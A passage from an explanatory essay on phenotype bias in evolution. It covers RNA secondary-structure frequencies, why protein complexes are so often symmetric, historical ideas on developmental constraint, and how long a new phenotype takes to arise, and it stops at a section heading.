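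The one clear exception they report is the shape `[ [] [] [] ]`, which at length 70 is much more common in RNAcentral than among random sequences. This shape includes the cloverleaf of transfer RNA, which carries amino acids to the machinery that builds proteins. They attribute the excess to how much researchers have studied transfer RNA, but a real excess in nature would look the same in these data. Either way, Dingle notes that the cloverleaf is among the most likely shapes for a random sequence, so it did not take a long evolutionary search to find.

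Another difficulty is that many database entries are related. Removing exact duplicates still leaves thousands of versions of the same molecule from different species, so the number of entries with a given shape partly reflects how widely one successful molecule has spread. *Making ends meet or just meeting at the ends?* (2026) compares five RNA families with shuffled versions of their sequences and notes that the sequences within a family are not uniformly random samples of RNA. Random sampling may predict the shapes of RNA as a whole without predicting those of any single family.

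Dingle and colleagues repeated the analysis with Rfam, a database organised by RNA family, and found qualitatively similar results. Rfam derives structures by aligning related sequences instead of folding each sequence separately. Rfam is therefore a good check on the folding program but a weaker check on the choice of molecules, because it also contains only RNA that researchers have found and catalogued.

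### Do the predicted folds matter?

The main analysis uses the same program to predict the shapes of natural and random sequences, so an error common to both could make them look more alike than they are. A similar program, related to the Vienna package, correctly predicted about 73% of the base pairs in known structures. Such programs also generally miss pseudoknots, in which bases in a loop pair with bases outside the loop.

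Experimentally determined structures provide a more independent test. Dingle, Schaper and Louis took 214 of them, none with pseudoknots, from the RNA STRAND database. Most had a number of stems within one standard deviation of the average for random sequences of the same length. Structures drawn at random from all possible structures would have had far more stems.

The skew in frequencies does not seem to depend on the details of the energy model either. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* (2026) describes a way to predict structures without the measured energies that the Vienna package uses. For all 16.8 million sequences of length 12, this method gave frequencies very similar to Vienna's for the 27 most common structures, although it found only 36 structures, compared with Vienna's 47. Because 12 nucleotides is very short, this result supports the general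 pattern more than any prediction about natural molecules.

Assigning each sequence a single fold is another simplification. *The non-deterministic genotype–phenotype map of RNA secondary structure* (García-Galindo, Ahnert and Martin, 2023) instead gives each sequence a probability for each fold. Martin found that phenotype bias persists in such maps at different folding temperatures. Dingle and colleagues also included alternative folds close in energy to the lowest-energy fold, and their results held. Small fluctuations usually change a few base pairs but not the abstract shape.

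### Longer molecules

Many natural RNAs are far longer than 126 nucleotides. *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns* (Ghaddar and Dingle, 2023) extended the comparison of level-5 shapes to length 400, using 30,000 random sequences at each length. The correlation between natural and random frequencies was 0.94 at length 100, 0.89 at 200, 0.79 at 300 and 0.44 at 400. The share of natural shapes that appeared in the random sample fell from 97% to 47%.

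They attribute the weak correlation at length 400 to noise. Around 10⁴⁵ shapes are possible at that length, and the 30,000 random sequences produced 12,149 different ones, so most shapes appeared only a few times. This explanation is plausible, but the data cannot rule out a real difference between natural and random RNA. Comparing two random samples of this size would show how much of the decline in correlation to expect from noise alone.

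Some natural molecules have unusual shapes. Among 30,000 random sequences of length 100, the shape of an RNA labelled pemK appeared only once. The most common shape was two stems side by side, which is also the predicted shape of a ribosomal RNA from a cuttlefish.

Ghaddar and Dingle counted structural features instead of whole shapes for RNA up to 3,000 nucleotides long. According to their fitted lines, a natural molecule of length 1,000 has about 72 stems and one with a random sequence has about 73. A structure picked at random from all possible structures would have more than 170. Natural and random molecules differed most in smaller features, with about 9 bulges (unpaired bases on one side of a stem) in the natural molecule and 13 in the random one.

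These differences are enough to tell natural and random RNA apart fairly well. Ghaddar and Dingle trained a classifier on the counts of bonds, stems, loops, bulges and junctions. Given one natural and one random molecule, it would identify the natural one about 86% of the time at length 1,000 and 72% at length 100. The result at length 1,000 was the same when they replaced the random sequences with scrambled natural ones, so it does not simply reflect the proportions of the four bases. Natural RNA structures are recognisably different from random ones, but the difference is small compared with the whole range of possible structures.

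### What selection can do without changing the match

Selection can be very strong and still leave the proportions of the shapes unchanged, so good predictions from ignoring selection don't show that it is weak. Suppose a million random sequences include 10,000 with shape A and 100 with shape B, and that one in a hundred of each does something useful because of its particular bases. If selection keeps only the useful sequences, it discards 99% of both groups, leaving 100 sequences with shape A and one with shape B. A is still 100 times as common as B.

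Dingle, Schaper and Louis favour a similar explanation. They suggest that many shapes are good enough for a given function, and that selection mostly refines the sequence within a shape. Comparing coarse shapes can miss this refinement, because two molecules can have the same level-5 shape but differ in the bases that bind a target or catalyse a reaction.

To test whether natural RNA looks random because its secondary structure does not matter, they also compared only molecules whose structure is known to be important (213 of length 55 and 172 of length 126). The match remained strong.

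If good-enough shapes are common, functional RNA is also easier to find than one would expect from the number of possible sequences. In 1969 the plant physiologist Frank Salisbury argued that useful molecules were probably too rare for evolution to find among so many sequences. *The simple emergence of complex molecular function* (2021) proposes that randomly assembled RNA on the early Earth could have performed a range of rudimentary functions before any selection.

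The match puts some limit on what selection has done. Among the shapes that random sampling finds, the average chance that a sequence is useful must vary much less from shape to shape than frequency does. But the match could arise partly because common shapes are also fitter. Common shapes are more robust to mutations, for example, and Ghaddar and Dingle acknowledge that such advantages may contribute. They think selection is unlikely to have adjusted the folding rules to make useful shapes common, because those rules come from chemistry and physics.

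Dingle and colleagues propose using random sampling as a null model, the result to expect if selection has no preference among shapes. Departures from it are then possible signs of selection. For instance, Dingle, Schaper and Louis found slightly more bonds in natural RNA than in random RNA, which suggests selection for stability. Selection can also leave traces in the sequence that a comparison of shapes would miss. *Can geometric combinatorics improve RNA branching predictions?* (2025) compares transfer RNA and 5S ribosomal RNA with thousands of random sequences, most of them shuffled to preserve how often each pair of neighbouring bases occurs. The range of energy parameters that produces a particular predicted branching pattern differed greatly in size between the natural and random sequences.

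### Why test-tube selection finds the same structures

In SELEX experiments, researchers start with a large pool of random RNA, keep the molecules that perform a chosen task, copy them and repeat. Different experiments often produce the same structure. The best-known example is the hammerhead ribozyme, a three-stemmed RNA that cuts itself. It has emerged repeatedly in the laboratory and occurs in all the main branches of life.

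Selection explains why these molecules can cut themselves, since the experiment keeps only those that do. Dingle and colleagues suggest that phenotype bias explains why they have this structure. The 13 hammerheads of length 55 in fRNAdb have structures that typically arise from about 7 × 10²³ sequences each, close to the typical figure for a random sequence's structure. There are many more possible structures with ten stems, but each arises from so few sequences that a random pool is very unlikely to contain one.

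This reading assumes that other structures could cut themselves about as well as the hammerhead does. Dingle, Schaper and Louis think it unlikely that an efficient ten-stemmed ribozyme is physically impossible, but they had no example. If the hammerhead is also the best self-cutting structure, selection and phenotype bias would both favour it, and we could not tell their effects apart from its repeated appearance alone. A better test would be to design self-cutting RNAs with rare structures and measure how well they work. If they worked as well as the hammerhead, their absence from SELEX experiments would be much easier to attribute to their rarity.

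## Why are so many protein complexes symmetric?

Many protein complexes are visibly simple because they are symmetric, whereas showing that natural RNA shapes are simple requires a compression algorithm.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a compact shape. Many folded proteins stick together to form complexes. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, is a complex of four chains. Each member of a complex is a subunit, and the patch of surface where one subunit binds another is an interface. A complex made of copies of one protein is a homomer, and a complex of different proteins is a heteromer. According to *Functional determinants of protein assembly into homomeric complexes*, crystal structures suggest that about 45% of proteins in eukaryotes (organisms such as yeast and humans) and 60% in prokaryotes (such as bacteria) can form homomers. *Modeling and Structure Determination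 of Homo-Oligomeric Proteins* reports that fewer than 5% of the homomers in one annotated collection lack symmetry.

### Symmetry and the number of interfaces

*Automated evaluation of quaternary structures from protein crystals* recounts an argument by the biochemists Monod, Wyman and Changeux that identical subunits can join in two ways. They can join face to face, binding through the same patch on each, which leaves no free patch and ends the growth. Or they can join front to back, with a patch on one subunit binding a different patch on the next. This leaves a free patch at each end of the chain, so more subunits keep joining unless the chain bends round and the last subunit binds the first, forming a symmetric ring.

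Symmetric complexes also need fewer kinds of interface. Take a ring of six subunits joined front to back, where each letter stands for a different protein:

| Order around the ring | Different proteins | Interface types | Rotations that leave the ring unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAAAA | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| ABABAB | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| ABCABC | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| ABCDEF | 6 | 12 | 1 |

Each type of protein needs its own front patch and its own back patch. If A and B in the last ring had the same patches, they could swap places and the order would no longer be fixed. So 12 suitable patches have to evolve for the least symmetric ring, but only two for the most symmetric one.

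Johnston and colleagues measured a complex's complexity by its number of interface types. They grouped 34,287 complexes from the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of protein structures, into 120 topologies, which record how the subunits bind one another. Three topologies make up 76.8% of the 1,778 complexes with six subunits. The most common topologies are highly symmetric and need few interface types, although symmetric topologies are rare among all those that six subunits could form.

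The argument about rings explains part of this contrast. More than four-fifths of the complexes in the collection are homomers, which consist of copies of one protein, and a homomer that stops growing nearly always has to be symmetric. Most of the possible topologies mix different proteins. So to explain much of the contrast, we need to explain why homomers are so common.

### A model built from square tiles

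Johnston and colleagues think random mutations find such complexes more often because they need fewer new interfaces. They tested the idea in the tile model mentioned earlier, where square tiles stick together into shapes called polyominoes. A genotype describes 16 tiles, each with a label from 0 to 63 on each of its four edges, which takes 384 binary digits. Label 1 binds only to 2, label 3 only to 4, and so on, while 0 and 63 bind to nothing. A computer then builds the shape:

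1. Place one copy of the first tile on an empty grid.
2. List every way of adding a tile, in any rotation, so that it binds to a tile already on the grid.
3. Pick one of these at random and add the tile.
4. Repeat until nothing more fits or the shape becomes too large.

The computer does this 20 times for each genotype. If the results differ, or the shape outgrows a 16-by-16 grid, the genotype counts as a failure.

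Suppose the first tile has labels 1 and 2 on neighbouring edges and 0 on the other two, and no other tile can bind to it. Each new copy is rotated a quarter turn from the last, and the fourth completes a two-by-two square. If 1 and 2 are on opposite edges instead, the copies form an endless line and the genotype fails. Four different tiles could also make the square, but they would need three matching pairs of labels instead of one.

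In the evolutionary runs, a population of 100 genotypes reproduced in proportion to fitness, with an average of one mutation per ten genotypes in each generation. A shape of s tiles had fitness 1/(|s − 16| + 1), so all 13,079,255 possible shapes with 16 tiles scored 1, and shapes with 15 or 17 tiles scored ½. Failures scored 0.

Only 17 of the possible 16-tile shapes have the highest symmetry, meaning that they look the same after a quarter turn. Five of the 17 also have mirror symmetry. The 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over in 50,000 runs, roughly 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes. Each consists of four copies of a four-tile part, so it needs at most four kinds of tile, while some other shapes seem to need 16.

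Selection explains why the winning shapes have 16 tiles, but not why they are symmetric. They are symmetric because mutations produce symmetric shapes more often. When Johnston and colleagues drew 100 million genotypes at random, the frequencies of the 16-tile shapes closely matched their frequencies in the evolutionary runs.

The bias also persisted when each shape had a random fitness between 0 and 1. But these values changed with every run, so no shape had a consistent advantage. The experiment therefore does not show how much fitter an asymmetric shape would have to be to overcome the bias.

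Frequency falls with the number of interface types in much the same way in the tile model and the protein data. Johnston and colleagues drew the simplicity-bias ceiling over both with a slope of 0.75 per interface type, which makes the ceiling for a ring of six different proteins about 180 times lower than for a ring made from one kind of protein. They attribute the closeness of the match partly to chance, because the model is crude. On a square grid, for example, a ring made from one kind of tile can have only four members, whereas proteins can form rings of six or ten with the same two interface types.

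### Is symmetry useful?

Symmetry has several advantages that selection could favour. *Extent of Structural Asymmetry in Homodimeric Proteins* lists some from a review by Goodsell and Olson. One is cooperativity, in which binding at one subunit affects the others. RCSB PDB's *Symmetry Resources in the PDB* explains that once one subunit of haemoglobin has bound oxygen, the others bind it more easily. Symmetric complexes can also bind a target at several points at once, and a closed complex cannot grow into an endless aggregate like those in Alzheimer's disease.

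These advantages may explain why evolution keeps symmetric complexes. They are weaker evidence about how the complexes became common, because symmetry could have arisen first and become useful later. Johnston and colleagues argue that evolution, unlike an engineer, cannot plan ahead, so symmetry would have to bring an immediate benefit in each of the many systems where it occurs. This is a reasonable objection to explanations based on future flexibility, but a weaker one to explanations based on a benefit that nearly all complexes share, such as not growing without limit.

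The tile model already includes the benefit of avoiding unlimited growth, so it does not rule that benefit out. Shapes that grow without limit have zero fitness in the evolutionary runs and are excluded from the frequencies from random sampling. The model also cannot test the value of cooperativity, because its tiles have no function beyond sticking together. But it does show that a strong preference for symmetry can arise among equally fit shapes.

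Selection can also work against symmetry. After two critics stressed the uses of asymmetry in the brain, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues agreed in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022) that asymmetric structures are often useful. They added that even protein complexes deviate slightly from perfect symmetry, partly because a perfect fit would force unnatural bonds and angles at the interfaces.

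### Do identical surfaces stick together more strongly?

Another explanation, based on the physics of binding, is that a random protein surface is more likely to bind strongly to a copy of itself than to a different surface. Suppose a surface has ten positions in five mirror pairs, and four of the positions are sticky, which gives 210 possible patterns. Two surfaces bind strongly only if every sticky spot on one faces a sticky spot on the other. When a surface meets a copy of itself, each position faces its mirror partner, so the surface binds strongly if its sticky spots fill two whole pairs. Ten of the 210 patterns do this, or one in 21. For two different random surfaces, the chance of a perfect match is one in 210.

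Lukatsky, Shakhnovich and colleagues argue more generally, in *Structural similarity enhances interaction propensity of proteins*, that a surface that binds to itself needs only half of its pattern to arise by chance. They also simulated random surfaces with realistic mixtures of amino acids. From the difference in binding energy between pairs of identical and different proteins, they estimated that identical pairs should be about 150 times more common than their concentrations alone would predict. Experiments on yeast, worms, flies and humans had found 25 to 200 times more identical pairs than expected.

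The effect does not depend on the details of the forces. In *Statistically enhanced self-attraction of random patterns*, Lukatsky, Zeldovich and Shakhnovich proved for a simple model that pairs of identical surfaces have the same average binding energy as pairs of different surfaces, but exactly twice the variance. Unusually strong attraction and repulsion are therefore more common between identical surfaces, and only the strongly attractive pairs form complexes.

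Like the tile model, this account needs no selection for symmetry itself. Here symmetric pairs are common because they bind strongly, whereas in the tile model symmetric shapes are common because they take less genetic information to specify. We can't use the tile model to learn how much binding strength contributes in nature, because all its bonds are equally strong and no label binds to itself, so two identical tiles cannot join face to face. The calculation by Lukatsky and colleagues covers only pairs of surfaces, so it does not explain rings joined front to back. Both effects could easily operate at once.

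*Conserved asymmetry underpins homodimerization of Dicer-associated double-stranded RNA-binding proteins* notes that a mutation in a homomer changes every copy of the protein. One helpful mutation can therefore create two new contacts between a pair of subunits, so a symmetric complex can evolve in fewer steps than an asymmetric one.

### Does the database favour symmetric complexes?

Most structures in the Protein Data Bank come from crystals, and some proteins crystallise more easily than others. *Analysis of solvent content and oligomeric states in protein crystals* reports that complexes of three, four or six subunits tend to form crystals whose symmetry can include that of the complex. The Dicer paper suggests that asymmetric pairs may be harder to crystallise. They are also harder to study by nuclear magnetic resonance, which needs no crystal, because each atom has different surroundings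 in the two subunits and so gives two signals. Crystallisation can also create false complexes by pressing together proteins that do not bind in the cell.

Schweke, Pacesa and colleagues (2024) offer a partial check in *An atlas of protein homo-oligomerization across domains of life*. They used AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, to look for homomers among nearly all the proteins of four species, then combined the predictions with laboratory surveys of which proteins occur together in complexes. In their analysis, more than 90% of the known complexes in the bacterium *E. coli* were symmetric, as were 60% to 65% of those in yeast and humans.

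This makes it unlikely that symmetry is common only in the database. But the check is not fully independent, because AlphaFold2 was trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank. Schweke and colleagues also used the proteins in a complex to infer whether it was symmetric, instead of observing its structure. Their percentages are better evidence that most complexes are symmetric than they are for the exact frequencies that Johnston and colleagues compared with the tile model.

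### Reusing parts in three dimensions

Agrawal and colleagues extended the tile model to three dimensions with a cube model that separates symmetry from the amount of information a structure needs. They drew a billion random sets of rules, each with five kinds of cube, and only 1.7% of the sets reliably built a single finite structure.

There are about 10¹⁴ possible shapes with 20 cubes, and only one has all 48 symmetries of a cube. About one in 30 of the rule sets that built a 20-cube shape built this one. Half of these rule sets built one of 29 shapes, all symmetric. The comparison with all 10¹⁴ shapes somewhat exaggerates the bias, because five kinds of cube are too few to build many of them. An L-shape of 20 cubes, for instance, would need 19 kinds. The two-dimensional runs avoided this problem by allowing 16 kinds of tile for 16 positions.

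Symmetry alone does not make a shape common, however. A flat square of four cubes and a straight rod of four cubes have the same symmetry, yet the square was the most frequent of the seven shapes that four cubes can form, and the rod was the least frequent. The square can be built from one kind of cube because a quarter turn moves each cube to the next position. The rod needs three kinds, and a quarter turn about its long axis does not reduce that number because it leaves every cube in place.

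A structure can also reuse parts that aren't symmetric with each other. In a T-shape of four cubes, no symmetry relates the stem to the two side arms, but all three can be the same kind of cube because they attach to the centre in the same way. In this model, a structure is easier to find when the same rules can build more of it, and symmetry is one common way to achieve that. The samples were random, with no selection, so they show which structures variation would produce but not which would survive.

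### Beyond shapes

A preference for simple outputs could also affect how a cell behaves over time. Johnston and colleagues tested this with an established model of the cell cycle in budding yeast, the sequence of events by which a cell grows and divides. The model has 60 equations and 156 adjustable parameters, such as reaction rates. They generated five million versions of the model by multiplying each parameter's natural value by a random factor between 0.25 and 2. For each version, they recorded how the concentration of one key molecular complex rose and fell over a full cycle, much as in the circadian-clock test.

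Simple curves were exponentially more common than complex ones, and the natural curve was both the simplest and the most frequent of those found. This fits the idea that evolution found the cycle easily, but two other explanations are possible. The natural curve may be common partly because all the random versions stayed fairly close to the natural parameters. Selection would also favour this curve if a cell needs a simple rise and fall to divide properly.

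The evidence for whole organs is more indirect. Johnston and colleagues cite studies in which mutations made teeth and leaves simpler more often than more complex. A model of tooth development also suggests that simpler teeth evolved earlier. In their reply to critics, Johnston and colleagues predict more generally that early forms should be simpler than later ones and that random mutations should tend to simplify. Neither prediction is unique to their theory, since mutations damage an elaborate structure more easily than they build one, and complex organs would probably come later under almost any account of evolution.

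Better tests are difficult because development is much harder to model than RNA folding, and there are far fewer data. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* makes this point and also reports simplicity bias in biomorphs, which are branching figures that imitate the growth of an organism.

Johnston and colleagues also concede that their argument may fail for traits that depend on many genes. If each gene pushes a trait slightly up or down, mutations may produce variation fairly evenly in all directions, leaving little bias. Populations also have plenty of existing variation in such traits, so selection can change them without waiting for a new mutation. Because phenotype bias concerns the origin of new forms, they expect it to matter most over long periods.

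## Who argued earlier that variation itself gives evolution direction?

The idea that the origin of new forms needs its own explanation, separate from their spread, is more than a century old. The standard view in the twentieth century was that mutation supplies small changes in every direction, so any trend in evolution must come from selection. Stephen Jay Gould, whom Dingle and colleagues quote, described variation on this view as an "isotropic sphere", the same in all directions. Several biologists rejected this view long before anyone could count how many genotypes produce each phenotype.

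### The arrival of the fittest

The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries thought that new species arise from existing ones in sudden leaps, which he called mutations. In *Species and Varieties*, DeVries (1906) describes natural selection as "only a sieve" that determines which of the new forms survive. The book ends with a remark, credited to Arthur Harris, that selection can explain which forms survive but "cannot explain the arrival of the fittest."

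De Vries thought that species mutate in all directions, and he named selection as the one directing cause of the broad lines of evolution. His breeding records are closer to phenotype bias than his theory is. Among roughly 50,000 evening primroses, the form *oblonga* appeared about 350 times and *gigas* only once. He had no way to predict such differences. Geneticists later traced many of these forms to unusual numbers of chromosomes, so they are not typical mutations.

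### Physical form and regular monsters

In *On Growth and Form* (1917), the Scottish zoologist D'Arcy Thompson argued that physical forces shape living things much as they shape drops and bubbles. He discussed the spiral arrangement of leaves on a stem, which Amundson uses as a test case in *Two Concepts of Constraint* (1994). In many plants, each leaf sits a fixed fraction of a turn from the one before, such as 3/5. The numbers in these fractions usually come from the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. As the numbers grow, the angle between leaves approaches 137.5 degrees, at which no leaf sits exactly above another.

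The American mathematician Chauncey Wright saw this as an adaptation for catching light. Thompson objected that infinitely many other angles would also prevent exact overlap. He added that the low fractions, which let leaves overlap often, are much more common in plants than the high ones.

In 1977 G. J. Mitchison proposed a mechanism in which a plant's growing tip and existing leaves produce a substance that inhibits new leaves, and the next leaf forms at the first place where its concentration is low enough. Fibonacci spirals then follow from the geometry, whether or not they help the plant capture light. Mitchison showed that many other mechanisms for spacing leaves give the same result. As in the frequency argument, a pattern is common because many different causes lead to it. But Mitchison did not count those causes, so the model gives no probability for each pattern.

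The Catalan biologist Pere Alberch looked for similar regularities in abnormal embryos. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller explain in *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas* (2024) why he found "natural monsters" so informative. Selection acts strongly against animals with one eye or two heads, so it can't be why these forms exist. The same kinds of abnormality also recur in different species, although they should vary endlessly if development could go wrong in any direction.

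Alberch and Emily Gale also treated the developing limbs of frogs and salamanders with a drug that stops cells from dividing. With fewer cells available, frogs tended to lose the first toe, while salamanders lost toes from the other side of the foot. Frog and salamander species that have lost toes during evolution mostly show the same difference. In both groups, the toes that form last disappear first. Any mutation that leaves the limb with too few cells should therefore have much the same effect, whichever gene it changes.

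Galis and colleagues disputed this account, arguing that when a species loses a toe in evolution, the toe still begins to form but is then destroyed. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller replied that this would not explain why frogs and salamanders lose different toes.

Alberch came closest to the frequency argument in a diagram of an imaginary organism whose development depends on two adjustable quantities. Lines divide the diagram into regions, and every point within a region gives the same phenotype. Phenotypes with larger regions are more stable, because a small change is less likely to cross a line. The area of a region corresponds to the size of a neutral set, and the phenotype's stability corresponds to mutational robustness. *Del gen al fenotipo* (Alberch, 1991) treats the genotype-phenotype map as a nonlinear dynamical system, in which equal genetic changes can have very unequal effects. Alberch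 did not measure the regions for a real organism or ask whether the large ones belong to simple phenotypes.

### Developmental constraint and structuralism

Such work made developmental constraint a focal point of the 1980s debate over whether embryology matters to evolution, according to *From developmental constraint to evolvability*. In a 1985 paper, John Maynard Smith, Alberch, Brian Goodwin, Stuart Kauffman and five others gave the standard definition of a developmental constraint as a bias in the production of variant phenotypes, or a limit on their variability, that results from how the developmental system works. They had no doubt that such constraints matter, but urged "extreme caution" in using them to explain evolutionary trends.

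Phenotype bias fits this definition, which covers both forms that cannot arise and forms that arise less often. But many familiar constraints are accidents of history. Dingle and colleagues give the example of the five digits of land vertebrates, where another number might become fixed if evolution started again. They expect RNA to show broadly the same shapes every time, because the folding rules, rather than an ancestor's form, determine how often each shape arises.

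Goodwin, a Canadian biologist, went further with an approach called structuralism, which looks for general laws of biological form and treats selection as secondary. On this view, genes set the conditions under which an embryo develops, but the physics and chemistry of development determine which forms are possible. One of his examples was *Acetabularia*, a giant single-celled alga that grows rings of fine hairs and later sheds them, with no obvious benefit. He and his co-workers developed a model of the growing cell, in which rings formed without fine adjustment. He concluded that the alga makes rings because such a cell readily produces them.

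Goodwin also suggested that spiral leaf arrangements may be the most common kind simply because development is most likely to produce them. This is nearly the frequency argument. To test it, he would have needed an independent estimate of how often development produces each arrangement. Random sampling now provides comparable estimates for RNA.

### The selectionist criticism and the reply

Many evolutionary biologists thought these arguments added little. *Development and Evolution* recounts that critics called the proponents typological thinkers because they studied patterns shared by all mammals or all vertebrates and showed little interest in differences within a species, which are what selection acts on.

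Others replied that they already accepted constraints. Richard Dawkins listed a lack of suitable variation among the reasons adaptation is imperfect, and remarked that no mammal will grow an angel's wings unless its embryos can vary in that way. The ecologists David Stephens and John Krebs argued that finding a constraint depends on thinking about adaptation, because a biologist first works out the best design and then asks why the animal falls short of it. Population geneticists also objected that mutation is too weak to push evolution against selection, though whether this is true depends on how quickly new forms appear.

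Amundson answers that the two sides mean different things by "constraint". Stephens and Krebs mean something that keeps an organism from being as well adapted as it could be, while Alberch means a limit on the forms development can produce, whether or not a better form exists.

Karl Niklas found in computer simulations that some spiral leaf patterns catch less light than others, but that a plant can make up for this by changing the tilt of its leaves or the distance between them. He concluded that the pattern is not strictly a developmental constraint, since it need not reduce performance. Amundson points out that the plant still can't grow its leaves in just any arrangement. Biologists can discover that limit by studying how leaves form, without first deciding which arrangement would be best.

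When the body shapes of many species are plotted on a chart, they form clusters with gaps between them. In 1982 Alberch proposed a thought experiment to test whether selection or development keeps those gaps empty. The animals in one cluster would breed for many generations with as little selection and as much mutation as possible. Their descendants should gradually fill the gaps if selection had kept them empty, but most of the gaps should remain if development was responsible.

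Nobody can run this experiment on whole animals, but folding random RNA sequences comes close. Even without selection, the sequences produce only a small part of the possible shapes. This result supports Amundson's claim that researchers can find limits on form without reference to adaptation. It does not show what happens when selection favours a form that rarely arises. Amundson stresses that a limit on form does not by itself imply anything about how well adapted an organism is.

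### Order for free

In 1969 Kauffman asked how a network of genes that switch one another on and off would behave if its connections were random. In a random Boolean network, each of N genes is either on (1) or off (0) and receives inputs from K genes chosen at random. Each gene has a randomly chosen rule that gives its next state for every combination of its inputs. With two inputs there are 16 possible rules, the same 16 as in Fink's example of moods. All the genes update at the same time.

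Here is a network with three genes and two inputs each:

- A turns on if B and C are both on.
- B turns on if A or C is on, or both.
- C turns on if exactly one of A and B is on.

Start with only A on, which we can write as 100. A turns off, because B and C are both off. B and C turn on, because A is on. The next state is therefore 011, and applying the rules repeatedly gives

100 → 011 → 111 → 110 → 010 → 001 → 010 → …

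From the fifth state onwards, the network alternates between 010 and 001. Of the two remaining states, 101 leads to 011 and then to the same cycle, while 000 never changes. So seven of the eight starting states end in one cycle. Such an end point is called an attractor, and the states that lead to it are its domain of attraction. Hordijk and Altenberg (2019) apply the same terms to the development of embryos.

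A network of N genes has 2ᴺ states, so it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle. If every gene receives input from all the others, a typical cycle has around 2^(N/2) states, or about 10³⁰ for 200 genes. In Kauffman's simulations where each gene received two inputs (K = 2), the typical cycle length and the number of different cycles both grew only as the square root of N, which is about 14 for 200 genes. He proposed that each cycle corresponds to a type of cell, such as a liver or skin cell. He called the result "order for free" because the networks were random and nothing had selected them for orderly behaviour.

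The order comes mainly from genes that stop changing. In 14 of the 16 rules for two inputs, at least one input has a value that determines the output regardless of the other input. In the example, A stays off whenever B is off, whether C is on or off. A gene that has stopped changing can therefore hold others fixed, and in a large network most genes eventually stop changing.

The claim about the number of cycles was wrong. Early simulations started from only a limited number of states, so they missed cycles that few states lead to. More careful counts around 2001 suggested that the number grows in proportion to N, and later counts suggested that it grows faster. In 2003 Björn Samuelsson and Carl Troein proved that for K = 2 the average number of cycles grows faster than any power of N. Fink and Forrest Sheldon later proved that the number grows exponentially in a related kind of network with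 one input per gene. Large networks therefore have far too many cycles for Kauffman's square-root rule to explain the number of cell types.

The missed cycles resemble the rare RNA shapes that random sampling misses, but the genotype in Kauffman's model is the set of connections and rules, not the starting state. To measure phenotype frequencies, we would have to draw many networks and record how often each pattern of activity appears. Kauffman's theory describes typical behaviour, such as how long cycles are and how many genes stop changing, whereas the frequency argument predicts how often each individual outcome appears. Kauffman's result is also about stability over time, and a stable pattern of activity can still take a long description.

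### How new forms become reachable

Fontana and Buss (1994) reused the old phrase about arrival in the title of their paper *The Arrival of the Fittest*, which addresses the more basic question of how organisation could arise at all. They point out that evolutionary theory describes how genes, individuals and populations change but assumes that they already exist. To study the question, they used an artificial chemistry in which the molecules are mathematical functions written in lambda calculus, a notation that lets one function take another as its input. When two functions meet, the computer applies one to the other and adds the result to the mixture, then removes a function at random to keep the total constant.

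A function that returns its input unchanged copies any function it is given, and functions that copied themselves or one another soon dominated the mixture. When Fontana and Buss prevented copying, the mixture settled into groups of functions that kept producing one another. Many different pairs of functions can yield the same product, much as many genotypes can yield the same phenotype. But the model has no genotypes that mutate, so it offers little evidence about which variants an existing organism will produce.

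The evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner used the phrase again as the title of his 2014 book on innovation, *Arrival of the Fittest*. In it he addresses how a population can find new forms without first losing the one that keeps it alive. Maynard Smith had illustrated a possible answer in 1970 by turning WORD into GENE one letter at a time, through WORE, GORE and GONE, so that every step is a real word.

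Genotypes with the same phenotype form a genotype network when single mutations connect them. Wagner (2011), in *Genotype networks shed light on evolutionary constraints*, reports that such networks extend far through the space of possible genotypes in large molecules such as RNA and proteins, in circuits of genes that regulate one another, and in the networks of chemical reactions in a cell. A population can therefore spread along a genotype network without changing its phenotype and come within one mutation of many new phenotypes.

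For example, in the four-digit map with the stop signal "11", the inputs 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111 all give the output 11. Every mutation of 1100 that changes the output removes the stop signal. But two neutral mutations can turn 1100 into 1110 and then 1111. One more mutation can then give the output 011 or 1011, neither of which can be reached from 1100 in a single mutation.

Like the frequency argument, this account depends on many genotypes sharing a phenotype. It explains how new phenotypes become reachable, but not which ones are likely to appear first in a population. In the example, eight mutations lead out of the network. Five give the undefined output, two give 011 and one gives 1011, the same order as their frequencies in the whole map. Dingle and colleagues report a similar pattern in simulations of evolving RNA, where the rate at which a new shape appears is roughly proportional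 to its frequency among all sequences.

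## When does a common form win over a fitter one?

Common forms tend to appear sooner, so a useful one may take over a population before a fitter but rarer form has appeared. Schaper and Louis call this the arrival of the frequent. It happens mainly when mutations are scarce. If mutation keeps supplying both forms, they compete and the fitter one usually wins.

### How long a new form takes to appear

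In a population of N individuals that all have the same phenotype, each genotype has L letters, and each letter mutates with a small probability μ per generation. The population therefore produces about NLμ mutants per generation. If a mutation gives a particular new phenotype with probability φ, averaged over all the genotypes with the current phenotype, then the new phenotype arises in NLμφ individuals per generation on average.

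If these individuals arise independently, the probability that none has appeared after t generations is e^(−NLμφt). Setting this to one half gives the median discovery time:

T = ln 2 / (NLμφ)

With one mutant per generation (NLμ = 1), a phenotype with φ = 10⁻³ takes about 700 generations to appear, and one with φ = 10⁻⁶ takes about 700,000. The phenotype's fitness does not affect this waiting time, because selection cannot act on a phenotype that has not yet appeared.

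The probability φ covers only mutations from the current phenotype, so it is not quite the same as a phenotype's frequency. In a map that assigns phenotypes to genotypes at random, the two are nearly equal. In RNA they are roughly proportional, but φ is zero for some common shapes because no single mutation leads to them from the current shape.

Schaper and Louis tested the formula on RNA of length 20, starting from the third most common shape. Single mutations can change it into about 8,600 other shapes. In a population of 100, the most common of these appeared within about a thousand generations. After two billion generations, 42% had still not appeared, and finding them all would have taken an estimated 10¹³ generations or more. Discovery was about 14 times slower than the formula predicts, because individuals with the same or similar genotypes keep producing the same mutants. The order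 in which shapes appeared still followed φ closely.

### From appearing to taking over

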